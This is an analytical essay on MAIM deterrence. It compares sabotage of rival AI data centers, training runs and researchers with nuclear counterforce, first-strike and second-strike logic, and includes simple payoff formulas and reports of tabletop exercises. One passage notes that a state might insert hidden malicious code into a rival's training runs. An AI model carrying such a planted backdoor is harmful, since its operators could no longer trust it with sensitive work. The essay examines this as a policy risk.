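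The Intercept (2026) suggested that server farms may now have the same status as factories building bombs and warplanes. That may be true legally, but a server farm can also process a region's card payments, which a bomb factory usually does not. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, point out that international law has no category for "dual-use" objects. Each object is either civilian or a military objective, and they argue that decades of attacks on objects with both uses have blurred the line. Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel the view that military use makes the whole of an indivisible building a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must still weigh the harm to the building's civilian parts. Under either view, a lawful attack can still do much of its damage to civilians.

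### Building data centers far from cities

MAIM's supporters would address some of this by building data centers where few people live. Distance alone may not be enough, as the example of nuclear weapons shows. China has built three new fields of missile silos in isolated deserts, and Acton cites an estimate that an attack on them would kill millions of people even if the authorities ordered everyone to take shelter. Without such an order, the deaths could reach tens of millions. Most would be in Beijing, which is 700 kilometers from the nearest field but usually downwind.

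Conventional attacks on data centers produce no radioactive fallout, so distance would protect the neighbors much better than it would in a nuclear attack, but it does not protect users, who may live anywhere. A bank in Dubai that depends on a data center loses service when the center is knocked out, however far away it is. In Iran's video threatening Stargate, a $30 billion AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the site looks like an empty spot near the coast, according to TechSpot. An attack there might kill few people but still interrupt services for many.

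Delaney's version of the idea is more demanding. His suggestions for those who favor MAIM include building data centers in remote places and also keeping them apart from critical civilian and military infrastructure, which would reduce loss of life and the risk of escalation. A company could train its most advanced models at one site and serve customers from another, each with its own power supply.

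Just Security describes similar arrangements for military computing. South Korea has a separate data center for sensitive defense documents, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon makes self-contained data centers that the US Department of Defense can use away from civilian systems. But separation has drawbacks. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces storage and advanced chips that state-owned data centers could not provide alone. AI companies would presumably no longer be able to move chips freely between research and paying customers.

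A developer that feared sabotage might even prefer to train AI in a data center that also serves banks and hospitals, because a rival would then have to accept more harm and a greater risk of war to stop the training run. Moving the run to an isolated site would reduce both. MAIM's supporters want rivals to have such a target, but the developer has little reason to provide one unless its government insists, and a target that is less risky to attack may tempt a rival to strike first in a crisis. The clearest counterforce targets would therefore exist only if states had already cooperated a good deal.

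### When limited sabotage fails

The top of MAIM's escalation ladder consists of threats against assets unrelated to AI. These threats are more than a remote possibility, because each failed attempt at sabotage makes punishment more attractive. Suppose a state spoils a rival's training run, and the rival starts again with better security or spreads the work over several hidden sites. The saboteur still fears what the project will produce, but now has less time and can reach fewer AI targets. The rival's ports and electricity grid may be no harder to reach than before.

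The earlier model of a racing state gives a rough idea of how quickly the need for punishment grows. With V for the prize, F for the loss if the rival wins, C for the cost of trying and q for the chance that sabotage succeeds, the smallest punishment that deters is

R = (1 − q)(V + F) − C.

Let V be 100, F be 50 and C be 10, as before. When sabotage works 90 percent of the time, a punishment of 5 is enough. If better protection lowers the success rate to 50 percent, the punishment must be 65, which is worse than losing the race. Even if the protection also raises the cost of trying from 10 to 30, the punishment must still be 45. A saboteur is very unlikely to impose a loss that large by damaging a few more computers.

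Hendrycks and Khoja accept that failed sabotage could lead to something more serious. They say that if a rival hardened its project and refused to negotiate despite earlier warnings, other states could justifiably consider unspecified "sober next steps". They also suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. MAIM is supposed to reduce this danger through inspections and agreed warnings. But if those measures also fail, the saboteur has to choose between giving up and threatening something larger.

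A government could make the larger threat without calling it punishment. Delaney ranks possible attacks on American AI by severity, with cyberattacks at the mild end. The most severe is a set of high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the continental United States. Such an attack could set AI development back by years, even if the project had survived conventional attacks, so a government could describe it as denial. But it would also cut off electricity to a large part of the country, and the people living there would experience it as an attack on their society.

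Escalation is not automatic. Delaney thinks severe attacks are far less likely than mild ones, and expects a state to begin with attacks mild enough to leave time for negotiation. The state may also stop because it fears retaliation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, compare four futures, including one in which states threaten each other with sabotage. They rate the risk of war in that future as high, the same as if the United States raced to build advanced AI in a national project, and higher than under light regulation or an international halt. They list as an open question whether sabotage would provoke further escalation.

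The United States and Iran both threatened infrastructure during the Iran war. President Trump threatened to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that on April 3, 2026, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guard answered that Iran would strike Stargate if the United States carried out the threat. This exchange is not a clean test of MAIM, because it came during a wider war and failed sabotage of Iran's nuclear program cannot by itself explain the threats.

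Iran threatened an AI data center to deter the United States from attacking Iranian power plants, not to prevent superintelligence. TechSpot reports that the threat also covered energy and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders. RUSI suggests that Iran may have had a similar motive for the March attacks, to impose costs by scaring investors away from the Gulf and hurting American technology companies. A data center can thus be a target for denial or for punishment, depending on the attacker's aim.

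### Sorting five targets

The table sorts some of the main possible targets by what an attack would disable and who would suffer.

| Target | Closest category | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Remote training cluster | Counterproliferation, near counterforce | Outside customers depend on it |
| Shared commercial cloud region | Mixed military and civilian | Sabotage reaches only the AI project |
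| Power plant | Economic target, near countervalue | It supplies only the data center |
| Chip factory in a third country | War-supporting industry | The host country is already at war with the attacker |
| AI researchers | Attack on civilians | They take a direct part in hostilities |

Among attacks on AI projects, disabling a remote training cluster comes closest to counterforce. If the cluster has its own power and no outside customers, disabling it does little except delay the model. Such an attack still differs from nuclear counterforce because the model is not yet a weapon and may never become one.

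The shared cloud region is harder to classify because one attack could disable a dangerous project, a military planning system and a payment network together. Even if the attacker cared only about the dangerous project, the owner would lose all three and could reasonably treat the attack as one on its economy. If the attacker offers to spare the region in return for a concession on something else, as Iran did with Stargate, the region is a countervalue target even if it hosts a frontier model.

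MAIM's escalation ladder includes power plants as targets for open cyberattacks, well below the top rung. A gas turbine that feeds only one data center is in effect part of it, but a plant that supplies the public grid also serves homes, water pumps and hospitals. A saboteur may regard cutting their power as a side effect, but a countervalue threat would rely on that kind of harm.

Chip factories are further from the AI project, and some are in countries that have no part in the race. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. An export ban or a blockade might block it without destroying anything. Bombing a factory would deprive many other buyers of chips, perhaps including the attacker, and would draw the country where it stands into the conflict. Just Security explains that Iran's bombardment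 in the Gulf started a separate armed conflict with each of the two host countries. Such a factory supports the rival's future power, but it does not belong to the rival and is not a means of attack.

Researchers are the clearest exception to the claim that MAIM spares people. Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers as a possible response, ranking them as less severe than missile strikes on data centers. Killing researchers can slow a project, so it works partly by denial. Assassinations would kill far fewer people than an attack on a city, but the killing would still be deliberate. International law in principle protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether running a data center with both civilian and military uses could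 count as direct participation. A researcher training a model for possible use next year is further from the fighting than a technician who keeps a targeting system running today.

The counterforce label fits AI deterrence best near the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder, when a saboteur corrupts a training run or disables an isolated cluster, though "counterproliferation" is more exact even there. The label stops fitting when an attack has to disable something that people outside the project depend on. That can happen as early as an attack on the public power grid, two steps before open threats against assets unrelated to AI.

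## When vulnerable weapons tempt a first strike

Aiming at an enemy's weapons may spare its people, but it is dangerous when either side could disarm the other by attacking first, because each then gains by going first and has reason to fear that the other will. Strategists call this first-strike instability. They developed the theory in the late 1950s, when most American nuclear weapons were bombs for aircraft at a few dozen bases. Parts of the theory apply to AI projects, but when an attack seems near, the owner of an AI project has different options from the owner of a bomber.

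### Why attacking first can look safer

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the weapons a country could still use after an attack. He thought the common 1950s belief that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically confused these with the weapons a country owns. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even in ten separate, extremely strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

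Albert Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy targets that may be in shelters. A force that fails at any one of these is useless. Polaris submarines, for example, were good at surviving, but an enemy might jam their communications or destroy the centers that sent their orders. Even a weapon with a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles would complete its mission only 59 percent of the time.

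Wohlstetter thought that deterrence was "a matter of comparative risks". Soviet leaders might attack if they expected something worse from waiting, such as a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe or an American first strike. To put this in numbers, let B be a country's loss if its enemy strikes first, A its loss if it strikes first itself, and p the chance that the enemy will attack. If peace costs nothing, striking first is better when

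pB > A, or p > A/B.

Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of harm if its enemy struck first. If the country's own first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, it might suffer only 30 units by attacking, and it would do better to attack if it saw even a 31 percent chance of being attacked. If the enemy had a secure second strike, the country might suffer 95 units by attacking, and it would do better to attack only if it was more than 95 percent sure that an attack was coming.

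Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how p might grow. In his best-known example, a homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing. Schelling asked whether fear could multiply a small initial chance of attack in this way even if both sides were rational.

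In a simplified version, suppose each country has a 1 percent chance of attacking for its own reasons, plus a fraction m of the chance it sees of being attacked. If p is each country's total chance of attacking, then p = 0.01 + mp, so p = 0.01/(1 − m). The chance of attack doubles to 2 percent if m is 0.5 and rises to 10 percent if m is 0.9. With secure weapons, m should be close to zero, since a country gains little by attacking first. A later RAND study defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack on the other's homeland over a long period, such as 100 years. An annual risk of 1 percent leaves a 37 percent chance of avoiding such an attack for 100 years.

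A country with vulnerable weapons might also launch them when it detects an attack. It then depends on its warning system, which can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or the reverse. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling points out that, for a given budget, guarding more strictly against one of these errors generally makes the other more likely. Wohlstetter thought bombers had an advantage here because they could take off on doubtful evidence and turn back unless ordered to continue, whereas nobody could reliably call back a missile.

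### Counting warheads

In the 1970s both superpowers began to deploy missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a separate target. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in 100 silos, and its enemy sends two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo, a silo survives both with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so about 4 silos survive. The enemy needs only 20 missiles to carry the 200 warheads if each missile holds ten.

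Who gains from a first strike depends heavily on how many warheads each missile carries. The table shows hypothetical strikes in which both sides start with 100 missiles of the same type and the attacker sends two warheads at each silo, or one if it has only 100 warheads.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Warheads the attacker has left | Warheads the victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|
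| 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 800 | 40 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its own missiles and still faces 20. If each carries ten, the side that strikes first ends up with 800 warheads against 40. The extra warheads make each missile both more useful in a first strike and a more valuable target for one.

The victim's 40 warheads could still destroy dozens of cities. If each attacking warhead succeeds or fails independently, there is also a 98 percent chance that at least one silo survives. But a single fault in the attacker's guidance system could affect every missile and leave most of the silos standing. No country can rehearse an attack on this scale, so the attacker's leaders would have to rely on the calculation.

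Having fewer weapons can be more dangerous. If the odds stay the same but there are only 25 silos, the chance that none survive rises from under 2 percent to 36 percent. Schelling recognized that worrying about surprise attack can reverse the usual conclusions about disarmament.

### Counterforce from McNamara to Lieber and Press

McNamara announced his "no cities" approach, which targeted military forces instead of cities, in a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962. A missile is worth attacking only before it has left its silo, so a Soviet planner could easily read the speech as preparation for a first strike. McNamara soon turned to assured destruction, at least for deciding which weapons to buy.

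Later administrations returned to counterforce more openly. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, announced that the United States wanted more options for limited nuclear strikes, including attacks on military targets. The Soviet Union deployed 308 SS-18 missiles, which could carry up to ten warheads each, enough to send about three at every Minuteman silo. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability". The United States responded with its own ten-warhead missile, the MX. It eventually placed the MX in old Minuteman silos, where it was as tempting a target as the SS-18. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft also recommended a small missile with one warhead, which an enemy would gain little by attacking. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

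By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and by 2006 Russia had 55 percent fewer intercontinental missiles, 39 percent fewer strategic bombers and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in 1990, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance*. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) modeled a surprise American attack on Russia. They considered Russia the hardest case for their argument because its arsenal was the largest after the American one. Cold War analysts had used the same kind of model to show that neither superpower could win, but their results suggested that the United States could now destroy every Russian long-range launcher. In a shorter article, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, Lieber and Press wrote that the United States would probably soon be able to do this to either Russia or China.

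Lieber and Press extended the argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argued that accurate missiles were undermining hardening and better sensors were undermining concealment, the two main ways countries protect their weapons. Analysts usually measure accuracy by the radius within which half of all warheads land. A warhead that must land within that radius to destroy a silo has a 50 percent chance of success. If engineers halve the radius and the distance needed to destroy the silo stays the same, the chance rises to about 94 percent. Two such warheads per silo would on average leave fewer than one of 100 silos standing.

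In *Open to question*, Podvig (2006) replied that the 2006 model relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. According to Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, Russian commentators also rejected the model, and many speculated about why anyone had published it. Other critics accepted that the United States might be able to cripple Russia's forces, but asked what political stakes could justify the risk of even a small retaliatory strike. In a crisis, Russia could also raise the alert level of its forces by sending more submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons. This would make an attack much less likely to succeed, but it would also give an attacker a reason to strike before Russia dispersed them.

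Better accuracy and sensors have made nuclear weapons more vulnerable to a first strike, but the political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI will finish the process. He makes this case in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Fearon expects that a country facing a rival with AGI could use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect their controls from outside networks, and that the rival could never test its plan of attack realistically. Edward Geist, whom Lonergan (2025) discusses in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, goes further and argues that AI may help the side that is trying to deceive. If they are right, a state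 has less to lose when its rival builds AGI first. But its leaders may not believe this, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks that leaders' beliefs about AGI will affect stability more than the facts.

### What the owner of an exposed AI project can do

A country that expects to lose a missile can fire it first. The owner of an unfinished AI project has nothing comparable to fire, but can still speed up the work, hide it, disperse it or deploy the model early.

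Hurrying works if the owner can finish before its rival attacks, but it probably means less testing. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps argues for speed in the same volume. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when rivals do not know how far along the other is, so a shorter and more open race might leave less room for miscalculation. The openness seems essential to her argument, because a rival that thinks it has six weeks rather than a year may feel that it must act on its intelligence without spending a month checking it.

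Hiding an AI project makes it harder to attack, but also hides any evidence that it is harmless. An owner that moves a training run to an undisclosed site for commercial reasons will look much like one preparing an intelligence recursion. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

Dispersal looks less threatening, since extra data centers do not by themselves help a state attack anyone. Mueller counts this kind of resilience among the more attractive measures, though it may make companies less efficient. But new data centers take time to build, and a rival can watch the construction, so it will know roughly when its chance of stopping the AI project will fall.

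Deploying a model early is the closest parallel to firing an exposed missile. A state might use a half-tested model to run cyber operations or defend its own networks, hoping to get some use from the project before losing it. It could also copy the model to many sites, so that destroying the original data center would achieve much less. A dangerous model that has been widely copied may be as hard to recall as a launched missile.

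### When a saboteur should strike

All of these moves affect the would-be saboteur mainly by changing its chance of success later. Suppose it has a chance q₀ of stopping the project today and q₁ if it waits. Let L be its loss if the project succeeds, and c the harm it risks by acting today on evidence that may be wrong, including a needless war over a harmless project. Suppose also that if the saboteur waits, it will learn the truth and avoid this harm.

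If it strikes now, it expects to lose (1 − q₀)L + c. If it waits, it expects to lose (1 − q₁)L. Striking now is better when

(q₀ − q₁)L > c.

Suppose the loss is 100 and the penalty for acting early is 20. If the chance of success is 0.7 now and will be 0.4 later, waiting adds 30 to the expected loss. That is more than the penalty, so the saboteur strikes. If the later chance is 0.6, waiting adds only 10, so the saboteur waits. If the project will finish before the saboteur gets another opportunity, the later chance is zero and waiting adds 70.

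The pressure to strike comes from an expected fall in the chance of success, rather than from how exposed the project is today. A saboteur whose chance will still be 0.7 next month loses nothing by waiting. There is also little urgency if the project is well protected and the chance will only fall from 0.2 to 0.1. This supports both MAIM's advice to leave data centers exposed and Mazarr's preference for resilience, as long as the resilience is already in place. The dangerous time is the transition from exposure to resilience, when a rival can see that its opportunity is disappearing.

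Better evidence can make an attack more or less likely. Suppose the cost of 20 comes from a 40 percent chance that the project is harmless and a cost of 50 for attacking a harmless project. If inspections cut the chance of error to 10 percent, the cost falls to 5, and the saboteur should strike even if waiting would lower its chance of success only from 0.7 to 0.6. Inspections would protect harmless projects, but they might bring forward an attack on a dangerous one. This is probably a good trade if it also discourages states from starting dangerous projects.

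Sabotage that costs very little is harder to prevent. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would require so little investment that a state would have little reason not to try them, even if they were unlikely to succeed. If a deniable cyberattack costs only 2, a fall of three percentage points is enough to justify it. A missile attack on a data center could easily cost more than the saboteur stands to lose. The calculation therefore suggests frequent small attacks and few large ones, unless the small ones start to fail.

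A first strike on missiles protects the attacker, because the missiles it destroys can no longer hit it. Sabotaging a rival's AI training run offers no such protection, because the rival's hackers and missiles can still attack the saboteur's own project. This should weaken the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, since a state cannot save its own project by sabotaging first. It fears instead that the rival will finish. Sabotaging first could become protective if AI systems became the main tools of sabotage, because disabling the rival's AI would then also remove its means of retaliating.

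A rival may also have reasons not to attack the project. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to follow closely behind the United States, expecting to be better at putting AGI to use. China would then have much more interest in stealing American research than in destroying it.

### Game models and crisis exercises

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) also uses this game to analyze the race.

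This is a more pessimistic starting point than Schelling's, in which the homeowner and the burglar would both hold their fire if each were sure the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side sabotages the other even when it is sure the other will not, so reassurance doesn't help unless something also changes what the players stand to gain or lose.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since players in many repeated games cooperate to avoid later punishment. The threat of punishment works less well when one player might win so decisively that it need not fear retaliation, which may partly explain the result.

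Only the last extension gives the players a way out. Root adds accumulating risks that threaten everyone, such as misuse, loss of control of AI or its spread to more actors, and finds that these could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The risks give both countries a reason to hold back if each one's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. But if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever builds AGI, a country that expects the other to build it anyway faces the same risk whether or not it races, so the risk doesn't restrain it.

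Root's games show what follows from a set of payoffs, but they are not evidence that American or Chinese leaders have those payoffs. They also treat each country as a single player, although private companies do much of the work on AI.

Crisis exercises give some idea of how people would judge the stakes. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots in *Infinite Potential*. Participants acted as senior American officials advising the president, in a meeting led by a simulated national security advisor. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI.

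Participants had to decide whether to believe the claims about China's timetable and the American company's model. Their advice then depended heavily on how much of an advantage they thought the first country to reach AGI would have. Those who expected a large one recommended more aggressive action, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. The size of the advantage participants expected also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but endanger stability with China. Some participants worried more about the safety of AI itself and were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

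The participants disagreed about two parts of the saboteur's calculation, L and how much time they had. Their disagreement is evidence that people with the same information can reach very different conclusions about whether to wait. It is much weaker evidence of what a real government would do, because there were only six runs and the scenario itself supplied the 12-month deadline. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, describes them as two-hour tabletop discussions and says that their purpose is preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises also do not show how Chinese officials would react to an American moonshot.

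### The warning of a hair-trigger balance

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had this kind of confusion in mind when they criticized MAIM in March 2025. They argued that neither country would know when the other's AI had become dangerous, so each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might easily misread what it saw. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats this passage in a later essay and adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas under MAIM a standing threat to strike first is policy.

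Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause states to attack too early. They reply that any race for superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it.

They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the temptation to strike first. A state can have reason to sabotage a rival whether or not it has a doctrine of sabotage, but a doctrine can change the chances and risks it weighs. Inspections and a promise not to harden data centers would keep later sabotage likely to succeed, so a state would have time to wait. A graduated set of mild measures would make acting early less risky, so there would probably be more sabotage, most of it less destructive. If governments adopted the threat without the inspections, they would have more plans for attacking each other and no better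 evidence about when to use them. That version is close to what the critics fear, and it is the easiest to adopt because it needs no agreement with a rival.

The two sides also disagree about how clear the redlines must be. Lonergan doubts that a state can define reliable signs that its rival is reaching a tipping point, or that there will be a clear moment when AI goes from undeveloped to developed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague limits. For example, American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a rival's AI research could cross a vague limit without anyone outside noticing, or appear to cross it when it had not.

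If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, a saboteur's chance of success should also fall slowly, and no state would have to attack in any particular month. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. The greater danger may come from a leader that sees its rivals catching up, whereas MAIM's supporters mostly imagine a worried follower sabotaging the leader.

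## Whether a sabotaged program can retaliate

A nuclear first strike is less tempting if the victim can hit back hard enough afterward, which is the purpose of a second strike. Critics of MAIM have asked what would serve that purpose after an attack on an AI project, and its supporters have replied that MAIM doesn't need an equivalent.

### What a nuclear second strike requires

In his 1961 budget message, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Human Factor Deterrence* (1964), President Kennedy wanted to make clear to any potential attacker that enough American forces would survive a first strike and get through the attacker's defenses to inflict unacceptable losses. This covers most of what a second strike requires. Some forces must survive, the order to use them must reach them, and they must be able to do more harm than the attacker will accept. To be deterred, the attacker must know all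 this beforehand. The victim must also know who attacked, which Kennedy had little reason to mention in 1961, when only the Soviet Union was at all likely to launch a large nuclear attack on the United States.

A country can look well armed and still be weak. Wohlstetter complained that Americans were trying to match Soviet weapons, when one outdated atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. American strategic bombers also flew an average of only 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, including flights with partial fuel and no bombs. Many people believed that a third of them were in the air and ready to fight at any time.

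Wohlstetter also argued, against some commentators, that uncertainty alone would not deter an attacker. An attacker can study the victim's weak points and choose when to strike, so it may be much less uncertain than the victim. A country therefore has to reveal enough about its retaliatory forces to be believed, but not so much that an enemy can destroy them. The United States could do this with Polaris submarines by announcing how many it had without revealing where they were.

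### The project and the state that owns it

The question of whether a sabotaged AI program can retaliate could refer to the damaged project itself or to the state that owns it. With nuclear weapons, the two are hard to separate because the weapons targeted in a first strike are also the means of retaliation. If a first strike destroys every missile, bomber and submarine, the victim can no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons.

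A state usually cannot retaliate with a training cluster, because a half-trained model cannot attack anyone. Losing the model therefore leaves the state's present power to retaliate intact, including its hackers, air force and trade policy. The claim that "AI has no second strike" may be true only of the project, not of the state.

Iran's nuclear program, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as an analogy for MAIM, could not itself retaliate, but the Iranian state could. It did so in March 2026 with drone attacks on data centers in the Gulf. According to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime before. But the prospect of Iranian retaliation had not prevented the American and Israeli attack.

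Ukraine provides a closer example of retaliation in kind. In October 2026, its drones knocked out three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex in response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Russia's strikes on data centers had not disabled the drone force Ukraine used to retaliate. But the two countries had been at war for years, so Ukraine had little doubt about who had attacked and little fear of starting a war. A government whose training run fails in peacetime would have to worry about both.

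The distinction between project and state weakens if a state's best hackers are AI systems running in the same buildings as its next training run, because one attack could then disable both the hackers and the training run.

It may also be unclear which state should respond. The sites that Iran hit belonged to an American company but were in the UAE and Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, such sites may attract more adversaries who want to harm their rivals as companies build more of them. An attacker might reasonably expect a weaker American response to an attack on a site in Abu Dhabi than to one in Texas, and the host country might prefer to stay out of the conflict.

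Finally, the state may have only a limited time to retaliate. The game-theoretic paper that found no credible second strike in the AI race assumed that the winner would dominate everyone else. If a saboteur needs two more months to finish its own superintelligence and the victim needs three to work out who attacked it, the saboteur may be beyond punishment by the time it is identified. If the saboteur is not racing, the victim has no such deadline for its investigation.

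### Four ways to hit back

Nuclear retaliation would be an extreme answer to a spoiled training run, so the threat has to rest mainly on other means.

The most obvious way to retaliate is to sabotage the attacker's own AI project, but this may not hurt the attacker enough to deter it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sees the appeal of answering in kind but argues that the victim would have to threaten more. A state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own project to stop the leader's. Suppose it values its own project at 20 and values stopping the leader's at 60. If each side wrecks the other's project, the state comes out 40 ahead. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete, and for the same reason the United States could do little to Russia by attacking Russian AI. The threat works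 much better against a leader, which has the most to lose.

In MIRI's account of two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. The author acknowledges that this is a limited sample, but it suggests that governments might tolerate retaliatory sabotage as a routine setback in the race, even when both sides have a lot to lose.

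The victim might also retaliate with a cyberattack, using AI systems it has already deployed. Copies of a finished model can run in many places, so some should survive an attack on the cluster that is training its successor. It is less certain that they would still be reliable. Delaney points out that China might insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or just claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust its own models with sensitive work. This would be a little like a government doubting that its nuclear submarines would fire when ordered.

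The attacker may also have good defenses. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, notes that if advanced AI greatly improves cyberattacks, it should also help defenders find and disable them quickly. If both sides have equally good AI, the net effect is unclear. But successful sabotage may leave the sides unequal, since the victim would be using an older model against a rival whose newest model was intact.

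AI cyberweapons are also hard to use as a threat. To prove that it could break into a rival's power grid, a state would probably have to reveal something about how, and the rival could then fix the weakness. If the state revealed nothing, the rival might not believe the threat. The United States did not have this problem with its Polaris submarine missiles, which it could test openly without showing the Soviet Union how to stop them.

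Conventional military strikes are easier to threaten openly. Mueller observes that the United States already pays for armed forces designed to fight China, so threatening to use them may cost less than protecting every part of the AI industry. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He raises this as an objection to MAIM, but it applies equally to retaliation against AI projects. A retaliating state could choose other targets, however, and hitting a few ships or air bases might be enough.

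A government would have difficulty convincing anyone that it would risk war over a damaged computer project. Nuclear threats partly avoid this problem, because even a small chance of nuclear attack is frightening. Mueller argues that threats of smaller punishments have to be more believable. Leaders can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, but American and Russian leaders have failed to follow through on many such threats in the past decade. A state could also put its data centers near civilians to make an attack more likely to escalate, but MAIM's supporters recommend the opposite.

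Economic retaliation carries less risk of war. A victim could exploit the fragile supply chain for AI hardware, just as a saboteur could. But blocking the supply would do little against an attacker that already had all the chips it needed and was close to finishing its own AI program. The threat is also weaker if the victim has already used it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, so it can threaten to withhold only what it still sells. Some economic threats are easier to believe because carrying them out would benefit the victim. A sabotaged government might stop buying the attacker's network equipment simply because it no longer trusts the equipment.

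The table compares the four responses, assuming that the attack hit only an AI project.

| Response | Do the means survive? | Can the state use them on command? | Evidence needed about the attacker | Harm to the attacker | Can the attacker see the threat beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of its AI project | Yes | Usually | Strong | Small if it has little AI | Partly |
| Cyberattack by deployed AI | Probably, if copies are dispersed | Only if the models are still reliable | Strong | Very uncertain | Poorly |
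| Conventional strike | Yes | Yes | Very strong | Potentially severe | Yes |
| Economic or supply-chain measures | Yes | Yes, but they act slowly | Moderate, since the state can reverse them | Depends on trade between the two | Yes |

Survival is the easiest requirement for all four to meet, whereas in the nuclear case it cost the most money. The victim of sabotage is more likely to have trouble choosing a response that is both painful enough and credible, and proving who was responsible.

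### Finding out who did it

Mueller argues that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because very few could do it at all and American sensors would track the attack. Cyberattacks, sabotage by insiders and assassinations are easier to hide, and an attacker that expects to remain hidden has little reason to fear punishment. Mueller adds that attackers may gain less from attacks subtle enough to hide.

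A simple calculation shows how these two effects interact. Let G be what a state gains by sabotaging its rival and H the harm it would suffer from retaliation. Let a be the chance that the victim punishes the state if it is guilty, and f the chance that the victim punishes it even if it is innocent. Holding back is better when

(a − f)H > G.

Suppose H, the harm the attacker would suffer from retaliation, is 100. An open missile strike that gains the attacker 40 is not worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is 90 percent. A covert cyberattack with the same gain is worthwhile if the chance is only 30 percent. But if the cyberattack only delays the project and gains the attacker 20, the same 30 percent chance is enough to deter it.

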